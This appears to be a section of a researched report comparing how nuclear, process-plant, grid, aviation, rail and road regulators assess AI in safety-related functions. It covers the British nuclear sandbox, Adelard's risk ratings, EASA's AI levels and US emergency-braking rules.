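| Nuclear | Searching technical documents | Information | Presented by a reactor developer |
| Nuclear | Reading weld radiographs, sorting waste | Decides what a person or detector checks next | In development |
| Nuclear | Diagnosing faults in a sodium purification system | Advice | Tested at an experimental facility |
| Process plant | Running a distillation column at Yokkaichi | Control, with conventional safeguards | Deployed |
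| Process plant and other workplaces | Spotting missing protective equipment on camera | Advice | Reported to HSE as in use |
| Power grid | Predicting changes in grid frequency | Advice | Example in government guidance |

In 2026, Purdue University ran a trial of automated power control at its research reactor. Automated control does not always use AI, since a conventional feedback loop can also hold a reactor's power at a set level. The trial therefore does not show that AI has taken over a reactor's controls, let alone its shutdown system.

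### The British nuclear sandbox

ONR ran its sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026 with the Environment Agency, HSE, the defence nuclear regulator and four nuclear companies. In a regulatory sandbox, companies and regulators work through a new technology before anyone applies to use it. The participants drafted mock safety arguments for real proposals and considered only models that perform a single task, learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training.

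The first proposal, from Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station, is to use AI to check radiographs of welds. A missed defect could let radioactive material leak. One AI component would sort the radiographs into "cleared" and "with defects", and another would identify which defects need action. A radiographer would review every radiograph with a defect flagged as needing action, but only a sample of the rest.

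The target is to detect 90 per cent of actionable defects with 95 per cent confidence, the current industry standard. Under the formula for failure-free tests, a developer could show this by finding all 29 defects in a test of 29 independent, representative defects. A 90 per cent detection rate is only the threshold of SIL 1.

The human check adds little protection against misses. Suppose the AI misses 10 per cent of serious defects, and the radiographer rechecks one in ten of the films the AI cleared and finds 90 per cent of the defects in that sample. Together they still miss 9.1 per cent of serious defects. Sampling is more useful for detecting when the model has become less accurate.

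According to ONR, the developers trained and tested the models only on images of defects. Such a test cannot directly show how often the AI would reject a sound weld. Real defects are also scarce because manufacturing quality is high, so developers may need synthetic images or data from other applications.

The second group of proposals, from Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, concerns radioactive waste. In one, a camera would film drops of sludge, and the AI would measure how they deform to estimate how runny the sludge is. An operator would use the estimate to decide how far to fill a storage skip. The preliminary target is for the AI to be right on at least two drops in every set of three.

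If the AI were right on 80 per cent of drops and its errors were independent, it would meet that target in about 90 per cent of sets. But the model may make the same error on all three drops, because the sludge and lighting are the same. The developers had not yet created the training data, and planned to produce it by dropping materials with known properties on a test rig.

The other waste proposal uses AI to visually identify specific items, which operators now pick out by hand. A conventional gamma detector would then check the radioactivity of the items the AI identified. The manual process has not sent any waste to the wrong category, and the companies want to keep that record while working faster. The model's detection performance is currently about 80 per cent.

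If that figure means that the AI misses one item in five, the gamma detector would not catch the missed items because, as ONR describes the arrangement, it checks only what the AI has found. The detector would be a much stronger safeguard if it also scanned the waste that the AI had passed over.

The companies have good reasons to persist. According to estimates reported by ONR, the weld system could save about £20 million on a typical new power station, the sludge system £100 million to £500 million, and automated sorting over £400 million across Britain's decommissioning sites. Automated sorting could also keep workers away from radiation.

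### What the sandbox found

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it had limited information. It says the report is not a formal regulatory position, so a separate team would assess any real application.

British nuclear law mostly sets goals instead of prescribing technology. The operator must show that it has reduced risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until further ones would cost grossly more than they are worth. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers this approach well suited to AI because it can be applied without waiting for new rules. But no rule specifies how much evidence is enough. ONR expects that, in the near term, each application will probably need its own framework of evidence.

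The sandbox also identified practical gaps:

- **Skills.** Operators need enough expertise to question a supplier's claims, and this expertise is scarce in the nuclear sector. They remain legally responsible even when a contractor builds the AI.
- **Access to evidence.** Suppliers may refuse to share training data or test details because they regard them as intellectual property.
- **Changes.** Operators need a way to decide which changes to the plant, data or model require new tests.
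- **New uses.** A system that works at one site needs a new assessment before another site uses it for a similar task.

ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as experience accumulates. This makes sense only if the early controls measure how often the AI misses something, for example by having someone check the waste that a sorting system has passed over.

### Rating risk by autonomy and consequence

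ONR also commissioned two reports from Adelard, a safety consultancy. In the first, on the safety characteristics of AI, Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. Justifying a computer-based nuclear safety system in Britain normally requires evidence of excellent development and an independent assessment. Adelard argues that AI weakens both, because there is little settled good practice for developing it and independent assessors can often only test it as a black box.

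An operator can still justify using AI by showing that the plant tolerates any failure of the AI, that other equipment or people prevent the failure from causing harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. The first argument requires more than limiting the AI's outputs to a safe range. Adelard points out that a random number generator would also pass that test, so the operator has to show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative.

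The second report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), proposes two ways of rating the risk. One is based on the AI's autonomy, with the risk rated low if the AI only gives information or advice, medium if it has limited control, such as over a single valve, and high if it is fully autonomous. The other combines the effect of a failure with how easily people or conventional monitors would notice it.

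| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

The two ratings can disagree. The first, for autonomy, could be low if the operator calls the weld system advisory, even though no person will look at most of the films it clears. The second would be medium or high, depending on what a leak would do, because the failure is hard to detect. If the system clears a defective weld, the radiograph looks the same as any other cleared film. Adelard accepts that an advisory system can be high-risk if it misleads operators about critical decisions, so a regulator should not accept a low autonomy rating on its own.

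The second rating leaves out how often failures happen, because Adelard considers this hard to estimate for AI. The scheme is useful for deciding which systems need close examination, but it cannot replace a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because a monitor that misses one hazard in 1,000 could get the same rating as one that misses half of them.

Adelard recommends introducing AI in stages, starting with systems that have minimal effect on safety, such as those that predict maintenance needs. The next stage covers systems whose errors conventional equipment can contain, including an AI that shuts down a process and is backed up by a conventional system or an operator. Later stages cover systems that are harder to monitor and, finally, tightly constrained AI in safety-critical functions. For now, Adelard advises regulators and industry to develop their methods on systems that have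 at most limited control.

By Adelard's timetable, the first low-integrity systems could gain acceptance in one to five years, and control-room systems in three to ten. Adelard thinks the industry is still near the beginning of the first phase. In its sandbox report, ONR is somewhat more optimistic and sees signs that suitable system designs may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

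### The joint paper and the US regulator

The British scheme builds on a paper that the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published in September 2024. The paper sorts AI systems into four categories by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. NEI Magazine reports that the 27-page paper also covers human factors, integration with existing nuclear systems and managing AI from design to deployment. Adelard quotes its warning that people may come to trust an AI so completely that they are "no longer an effective backup". But CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, so an operator cannot win approval by following it.

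The NRC has since focused on finding gaps in its existing rules. In October 2024 it published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. In February 2025 the NRC data scientist Matt Dennis called the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt" to AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). In November 2026 the NRC still described its framework as "generally sufficient", though it said more guidance might help in some areas.

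The review nevertheless found potential gaps in 71 of the guides. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists eight categories of gap. For example, some guides assume that a person will carry out an action, and some testing programmes might leave out the AI. The review recommended new guidance on data quality, tests for rare events, fail-safe design and how to check AI predictions.

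An NRC working group then compared nine ways to fill the gaps. It preferred various forms of guidance, including a single guide to AI for all areas. Its least preferred options included writing new regulations, leaving everything unchanged, and relying on industry standards, which do not readily address the gaps. The group acknowledged that without guidance, neither an applicant nor a reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete.

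The NRC asked two national laboratories to stage a review of an AI application to find out what one might involve. Argonne wrote a mock application for an AI system that monitors a sodium purification system, and Sandia evaluated the application. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the AI system, which compares sensor readings with a physical model of the equipment and calculates which faults would best explain any difference.

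The reviewers asked how the applicants had divided their data for training and testing, how they had chosen the detection threshold, what would happen if operators removed a faulty sensor, and how operators would decide when to recalibrate the system. Vilim and colleagues concluded that the required accuracy should depend on how the AI affects the safety of the whole system, and that the most accurate model might not produce the safest system.

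This system was relatively easy to assess because it applies known physics, so a reviewer can check its equations as well as its results. A reviewer would have much less to check in a neural network that looks for cracks in images. The exercise is good preparation for reviewing plant monitors, but it does not show that the same method would work for AI vision.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has run a similar exercise. Participants from several countries developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

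In an opinion piece for Fierce Network, the communications analyst Stephen Saunders argues that the NRC long treated AI as just another software component and has only recently begun to recognise that it is different. He warns that the Trump administration's proposal to cut the agency's 2027 budget by about 8 per cent and eliminate nearly 200 posts would weaken its ability to refuse unsafe technology. Reviewing each application individually depends on expert staff, so a shortage would matter more than it would under detailed rules.

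### Standards for process plants

For process plants, much of the detail is in standards that regulators use as a benchmark for good practice. The main one, IEC 61508, contains very little about AI. Its 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among software design techniques. It makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1, and recommends against it at SIL 2 to 4.

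This entry covers only software that uses AI to respond to faults, so it does not apply to a camera that detects people. "Not recommended" also allows an exception if the developer justifies the choice and the assessor agrees, although engineers sometimes read the entry as a ban on AI. The rest of the standard is a larger obstacle, because developers are expected to trace each requirement through the design to the code and tests. The weights of a neural network do not correspond to individual requirements in that way.

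ISO and IEC addressed this problem in their 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The report first classifies an AI system by its role, which it calls the usage level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions in a safety function | A camera system that stops a robot |
| A2 | Works inside a safety system but makes no automatic decisions for the function | A model that diagnoses faults in the system's sensors |
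| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system but does not run in it | A tool that writes or checks shutdown code |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the shutdown system has to act |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function because of adequate separation | A production planner on a separate network |

The controller at Yokkaichi fits level C, so an assessor would still have to consider it.

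The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology, such as a simple model based on known physics, using existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that would provide enough assurance. For Class III, they cannot yet identify such methods.

The usage level and the class together determine what an assessor should ask for. An assessor can apply the normal standards to a Class I model even at level A1. A Class II model at that level needs extra evidence, for example about its training data and its behaviour in unusual conditions. A Class III model has no recognised route to approval in a safety function, though a plant could still use it at level D.

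The classes depend on the available methods as well as the algorithm, so a technology can move from Class III to Class II as methods improve. This keeps the report from going out of date quickly, but it also means two assessors could reasonably put the same people detector in different classes.

The technical report can only give information, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements for developers to meet and assessors to check. ISO and IEC use technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, and these rank below full international standards. In March 2026 Adelard judged that AI standards in general were not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessment.

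### Guidance for power grids and other infrastructure

Grid operators use conventional equipment for their fastest protection, such as the relays that disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. AI is more common in forecasting and in advice to control rooms, where an error may still matter if staff rely on the output.

In December 2025, cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical processes. This is the CISA guidance used in earlier sections. The agencies advise owners of grids, water systems and factories to understand the AI, decide whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and failsafes. The guidance is advisory and doesn't require anyone to submit a model for approval.

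The table below pairs its main risks with invented examples from a power grid.

| Risk in the guidance | Example on a power grid |
|---|---|
| Attack on the model or its data | An intruder changes readings so that an overload looks normal |
| Poor data | The training records contain almost no major blackouts |
| Drift | New batteries and solar farms change how the grid responds to a fault |
| Lack of explanation | An operator cannot tell why the model recommends disconnecting a line |
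| Extra workload | False warnings distract the control room during a storm |
| Dependence on AI | Staff can no longer balance the grid without the model |

Most of these failures also concern safety engineers, but the guidance does not set a required PFD or SIL. An owner who follows it will have better controls but will not know how often the AI misses a dangerous condition.

### Language models in plant operation

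The guidance warns against letting large language models make safety decisions because they can fabricate information, give different answers to the same question, and behave differently when the supplier releases a new version.

An owner can reduce two of these problems. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and the owner can switch off most of that randomness. Running a fixed copy of the model on the plant's own computers prevents unannounced updates. Neither step stops the model from fabricating information. A fixed model may give the same wrong answer every time, which is a systematic fault.

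Adelard considers it generally impossible to eliminate fabrication from language models, so the surrounding system has to detect and correct it. This is difficult in an emergency. Suppose an operator asks which valve isolates a leaking pipe, and the model gives the wrong one with no sign of uncertainty. The operator could catch the error by checking the plant drawing, but there may be no time to do so, and when there is, asking the model first saves little.

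Asking the model to explain its answer may not help either. Adelard questions whether the step-by-step reasoning some models write out shows why they reached a decision. A plausible explanation could make an operator more willing to accept a wrong answer.

Current nuclear practice mostly distinguishes between AI that provides information and AI that makes decisions. The NRC is working with its French and German counterparts on language tools that classify reports of past events, while experts still make the judgements. Adelard puts chat assistants for operators in its lowest-risk stage, provided they cannot interfere with safety functions. But it warns that AI-generated designs, software and safety documents can affect a plant directly if nobody checks them. For example, if a language model used only to draft a shutdown procedure omits a step, the error could go unnoticed until an emergency.

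### How much risk reduction can an operator claim?

The regimes differ most in how they treat AI in a risk calculation.

| Regime | Status | Risk reduction an operator can claim for AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear | Binding duty to reduce risk, with no separate AI rule | As much as the safety case supports |
| US nuclear | Binding rules, with AI guidance still developing | Decided application by application |
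| Process plants | Standards used as a benchmark | No more than tenfold in an ordinary control system, or more if the whole function meets a SIL |
| Power grids, under the 2025 guidance | Advice | No figure given, and language models should not make safety decisions |

The process industry standard IEC 61511 lets a plant claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from any protection that runs in an ordinary control system instead of one built to the safety standards, whether or not it uses AI. Suppose a fault would overpressurise a vessel once in ten years, and an AI alarm in the control system prompts an operator to prevent this. The plant can claim at most that the alarm and operator reduce the frequency to once in 100 years, even if tests suggest that they fail only once in 1,000 demands. The alarm must also be independent of the fault, so an AI controller cannot count as protection against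 its own errors.

To claim more, the plant would have to show that the complete function and its development process meet at least SIL 1. There is no accepted method for showing this with Class III technology, but the plant can avoid the problem by basing its main claim on a conventional shutdown system.

The British nuclear approach has no equivalent fixed limit and can also take account of benefits outside the safety function. For example, a robot that sorts radioactive waste may make more mistakes than a careful worker but spare that worker a radiation dose. Under ALARP, the operator can weigh the extra mistakes against the avoided dose. This allows useful systems that a reliability target alone might exclude, but it also requires the regulator to compare an easily measured reduction in dose with an increase in missed hazards that may be very hard to measure.

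## How do regulators of aviation, rail and road transport treat AI?

Transport regulators assess a type of aircraft, train or car that a manufacturer then builds many times, whereas regulators of nuclear sites and process plants mostly assess one installation at a time. Aviation, rail and European road authorities want evidence before a safety system enters service. The US road regulator lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and mostly acts after something has gone wrong.

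### What AI does in transport now

AI has the most authority on the road, where it can already brake a car without asking the driver.

| Mode | Task | AI's authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Recommending a cruise altitude | Advice | The US regulator has agreed how to show compliance |
| Aviation | Comparing a crew's options when something goes wrong | Advice | Shown to the European regulator in 2026 |
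| Aviation | Landing by camera | Control | Test flights |
| Rail | Detecting obstacles ahead of a train | Usually none, or advice | On trial |
| Rail | Finding track faults in images | Flags places for staff to inspect | In service |
| Road | Emergency braking | Brakes automatically | On nearly all new US cars, though not every system uses a learned model |
| Road | Driver monitoring | Warns the driver | In service |

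Aircraft also carry conventional automation that has great authority over the flight. *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Garmin's emergency landing system for another aircraft on 30 September 2026. Autoland can land a small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. It was first approved in 2020, before the FAA or its European counterpart had published guidance on assuring machine learning. Its approval therefore does not show that regulators would accept a learned model in that role.

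In a project that ended in 2020, Airbus tested a learned system that used image recognition to guide an airliner's take-offs and landings. Airbus used about 450 of the more than 500 flights only to collect video, and six to test the automatic system, with five take-offs and landings per flight. Even if all 30 landings were faultless, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the system fails on fewer than about one landing in ten.

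### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much it leaves to its user. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. mefby.vercel.app's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of EASA's latest concept paper, explains the sublevels.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
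| 0 | Processes information in the background | Has no direct contact with the AI |
| 1A | Improves what the person perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help with the person's goal | Oversees and can override |
| 2B | Acts automatically towards a shared goal | Oversees and can override |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted |
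| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

These levels measure how much authority a system has and don't account for the harm its failure could cause. A Level 1 display that fails to show an approaching aircraft could contribute to a collision even though the pilot makes every decision. EASA therefore also gives each system an assurance level, which is based on the worst effect of a failure and determines how much evidence the developer needs.

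The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that AI should only advise and that people must remain the sole decision-makers. It objects to rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. Its position would rule out EASA's Level 2, though EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### The evidence EASA asks for

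Developers of conventional aircraft software trace requirements to code and measure how much of the code their tests have run. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that this measure fails for a neural network because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage while revealing almost nothing.

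EASA's substitute is "learning assurance", evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, the developer has to do the following:

- Define the conditions in which the model will work, and show that the training and test data represent them.
- Test the model on independent data, including difficult conditions, and set a numerical limit on how much worse it could perform on new inputs.
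- Show that the model still behaves the same way after moving from the training computers to the aircraft.
- Explain the model's outputs in technical detail to engineers, and in a usable form to pilots.
- Record data for monitoring and accident investigation.

The limit on performance with new inputs is the hardest to supply. General mathematical limits for large neural networks are often too loose to be useful, and they usually assume that new inputs come from the same mix of conditions as the training data. Limits that rely on this assumption don't guarantee how a model will perform with volcanic ash on the windscreen if its training data included no examples of it.

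EASA has not yet turned this guidance into binding rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. Until then, EASA can set special conditions for individual applications. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the EU's 2026 amendments leave aviation's existing authorities in charge.

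In June 2026 EASA (2026) also published a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning. According to the unsigned summary, if an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would correct a bias in certification, which has traditionally counted the harm a system might do but not the accidents it might prevent. But the developer would have to estimate that benefit before the system had a service record, and pilots might become less watchful once they had the system.

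### Where aviation draws the line

Aviation has five assurance levels, A to E. Level E covers failures with no effect on safety. The table shows the other four, with the failure rates regulators allow for large aircraft.

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Allowed frequency | Open to machine learning at first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion flight hours | No |
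| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | No |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |

EASA will initially accept only models that the developer trains in advance on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited experience and the lack of accepted assurance methods. The software in today's airliner collision-avoidance system is level B, and automatic landing in poor visibility can require level A, so the restriction excludes learned models from two of the safety functions where they might matter most.

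The amount of testing needed suggests a similar dividing line. To show fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each could provide in a year. Showing fewer than one failure in 10 million hours would take the same fleet a century. Aviation authorities don't normally assign failure rates to software, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why they are reluctant to go above level C.

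### The FAA and the joint standard

EASA is writing general requirements before it approves many AI systems, whereas the FAA is starting with individual applications and expects broader standards to follow. In its AI roadmap, the FAA tells applicants to use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate. *Technical Discipline*, an FAA research page, nevertheless acknowledges that developers "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance" for machine-learning systems.

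The FAA fills the gap with "issue papers", in which it and an applicant agree on evidence for a particular project. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends cruise altitudes. It chose this function partly because a wrong recommendation has only minor effects, which puts the function at level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed to a method of showing compliance.

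The case is a useful precedent for documents and procedure, but much less so for systems that use cameras. The network in this case replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so testers can compare the two on as many inputs as they like. They can't test a camera system this way, because no algorithm can give them the correct answer for every photograph of a runway.

Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that EASA's roadmap forecasts fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA's makes no such forecast. In June 2026 the two agencies agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification and flight-deck automation, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*.

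A joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, could give both agencies a common basis, but it is late. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), show that in August 2025 it was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

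The first edition will stop at level C and cover only models that do not learn in service. It leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is treating separately. The slides describe each finished model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. A model counts as correct if it meets a performance threshold. If that threshold allows a model to miss 1 per cent of obstacles, the rest of the aircraft has to cope with those misses.

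### Rail signalling and the driver's eyes

Railway signalling is among the most strictly assessed technology in transport. Equipment that keeps trains apart usually has to meet SIL 4. European standards require a safety case and an independent assessment. But on most open lines, only the driver watches for obstacles, and no SIL has ever been set for how reliably drivers see them.

A learned obstacle detector therefore replaces something the standards never measured. It also needs a long range. A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs almost a kilometre to stop, so even a perfect detector with a range of 300 metres could only reduce the speed of impact.

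The EU's common safety method for railways sets out how a company can justify a significant change, and requires an independent body to assess the company's work. The company can follow an accepted code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one that is already safe enough, or estimate the risk directly. Perception systems based on machine learning are hard to justify in any of these ways. They have no established code of practice, and comparing them with human drivers requires data on how often drivers miss obstacles in each kind of weather.

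For direct estimates, the method gives target rates for technical failures. A failure that could directly kill a large number of people should occur no more than once in a billion operating hours. If it would affect only a few people but could kill at least one, the limit is once in 10 million hours.

Suppose an assessor applied these limits to collisions, and that once every 100,000 hours a train met an obstacle it could stop for. The detector would need a PFD of 0.01 to meet the less strict limit, which a developer could support with 299 failure-free tests. It would need a PFD of 0.0001 to meet the stricter limit, which would take almost 30,000 failure-free tests. The number of tests can therefore differ a hundredfold depending on what the assessor thinks the train might hit and whether it would derail.

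### A rail trial in Hamburg

In September 2021 a German research team fitted the front of a rail vehicle in Hamburg with colour and infrared cameras, lidar, radar, and position and acceleration sensors. The equipment recorded the track and its surroundings to provide data for developing driverless trains on main lines. It had no control over the brakes.

The OSDaR23 dataset, published in 2023, contains 45 short sequences with 204,091 labels for 20 kinds of object, such as people, tracks and signals. Several sensors recorded the same scenes, so a developer can check whether the lidar picks up something the camera misses.

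The trial provided data for building detectors but did not prove that any detector is safe. The number of sequences, 45, matters more for judging reliability than the number of labels. If each sequence contained one independent demand and a detector handled them all, the developer could claim a PFD of about 0.06, which is in the SIL 1 band. Even that estimate is generous, because ordinary journeys rarely include a real obstruction.

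A later German project, safe.trAIn, worked on the safety argument for a driverless regional train. Siemens led it from 2022, with partners from industry, research and certification. The researchers listed ways machine learning can go wrong, such as unrepresentative data or poor performance in unusual light, and turned each concern into requirements that a developer could test. This gives an independent assessor specific claims to challenge, but it does not settle how many missed obstacles a railway should accept.

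Railways want to reduce visual track inspections because automatic systems can check more track than people on foot. In the United States, BNSF Railway won permission to do this on parts of its network where automatic equipment measured the track's geometry. The federal regulator refused to extend the arrangement in 2022, and an appeals court found its reasons inadequate the following year. Measuring geometry does not necessarily involve AI, but when a learned model searches images for cracks, the regulator likewise needs to know which faults inspectors find that the new system cannot.

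### European approval and US self-certification

A manufacturer must get approval from a national authority before selling a new type of car in the EU, and the authority relies on tests by a designated technical service. EU law requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) and, in new cars since July 2026, a system that warns distracted drivers. The AI Act adds no separate approval because it leaves the AI requirements for vehicles to the sector's own rules.

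In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can buy cars and test them, investigate suspected defects and order recalls, but it doesn't approve a model before sale. If no standard covers a feature, the manufacturer can introduce it without passing a federal test.

Driver monitoring illustrates the US approach. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot might not be sufficient. The remedy was a software update, which no authority had to test before Tesla installed it. By April 2024 NHTSA had identified 20 crashes involving updated cars and opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

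A regulator that approves cars before sale may set weaker performance requirements than one that does not. The UN rule that Europe uses requires emergency braking in cars to work at up to 60 km/h. The US standard due to take effect later requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h.

### How much automatic emergency braking helps

A partnership of carmakers and NHTSA analysed US crash records and reported in 2025 that automatic emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in cars from model years 2021 to 2023. Jessica Cicchino found a similar reduction of 50 per cent in 2017.

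The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and less consistent. In 2022 Cicchino reported that cars with pedestrian AEB hit pedestrians about 27 per cent less often, but found no benefit on dark roads without street lighting, at speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning. About three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The average across all crashes therefore overstates the protection in conditions where many fatal crashes occur.

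Crash records are strong evidence that the function works, but they do not isolate the effect of AI, because some systems rely on radar and conventional rules while others recognise people with learned vision models. These studies mainly measure how often the equipped car hits something, so they can miss a crash in which it brakes for no reason and another car hits it from behind.

### Braking without cause

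In February 2022 NHTSA opened two investigations into unexpected braking. One covered about 416,000 Tesla cars, after 354 complaints in nine months. The other covered about 1.7 million Hondas, with 278 complaints, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. In 2024 NHTSA widened the Honda investigation to about three million cars.

That is roughly one complaint per 1,200 Teslas and one per 6,100 Hondas. This fivefold difference may not reflect how often the cars braked without cause, because the complaints accumulated over different periods, many drivers never complain, and the Tesla cases involved driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control as well as emergency braking. Drivers may also think a stop was unnecessary because they did not notice the hazard. To calculate a rate of unnecessary braking, NHTSA would need the distance driven, the number of activations, and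 enough sensor data to judge whether each activation was justified.

An earlier Tesla case had a clearer cause. In October 2021 the company released test software for its automated driving features. A communication fault between two chips could make a car detect a hazard that was not there and brake. Tesla withdrew the update within about a day, recalled 11,704 cars and fixed them with new software. It knew of no resulting crashes.

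### The US braking rule

Carmakers have already put automatic emergency braking (AEB) on nearly all new US vehicles under a voluntary commitment from 2016. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) shows that the commitment required little of these systems. A system could qualify by slowing a car by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and the other at 25 mph. A car that approached at 25 mph and hit the target at 15 mph could pass, although many current systems perform much better.

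The federal standard, FMVSS 127, is far more demanding. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), cars must avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. NHTSA predicted that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The main industry association has challenged the rule in court, and the case was on hold in April 2026.

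The standard also includes tests for false activation, in which a car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. They can expose an obvious fault, but two staged situations cannot show how often a car will brake needlessly over years of ordinary driving.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models struggled in preliminary tests to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency has asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

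Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group points out in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, that the government is also speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking too. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed removing the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The test results support the claim that the standard is hard to meet. They also show that current cars perform worst in the dark, when pedestrians most need the protection, so a delay has a safety drawback too.

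### United Nations rules on automated driving

Many countries outside the United States base vehicle approvals on UN regulations. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without the driver having to watch the road. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car must record when the system was driving and when it asked the driver to take over.

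The UN's vehicle forum then drafted rules for automated driving in general, with June 2026 as its target for adoption. The rules combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and safety case with simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring in service. The forum planned two versions, which could let countries agree on what counts as evidence even if they disagree about who checks it. One version was for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other was for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

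### Who has to prove what

| | Aviation | Rail in the EU | Road in the EU | Road in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Burden of proof** | The manufacturer must convince the authority | The company must justify a significant change to an independent assessor | The manufacturer must obtain approval | The manufacturer certifies itself, and the regulator has to establish a defect |
| **Software updates** | Changes to the approved design go through a controlled approval process | The company judges whether the change is significant | Changes that affect an approved function may need a new or extended approval | No approval beforehand, but repairing a safety defect is a recall |
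| **Reports after an incident** | In the EU, specified safety incidents within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt | Independent investigation of serious accidents | Serious risks, with extra reporting for automated driving | Safety defects within five working days of the manufacturer's decision |

Under the EU's railway method, a company judging whether a change is significant must also consider recent smaller changes. A developer who retrains a detector every month should therefore not treat each version as trivial if the updates together have changed how the detector behaves.

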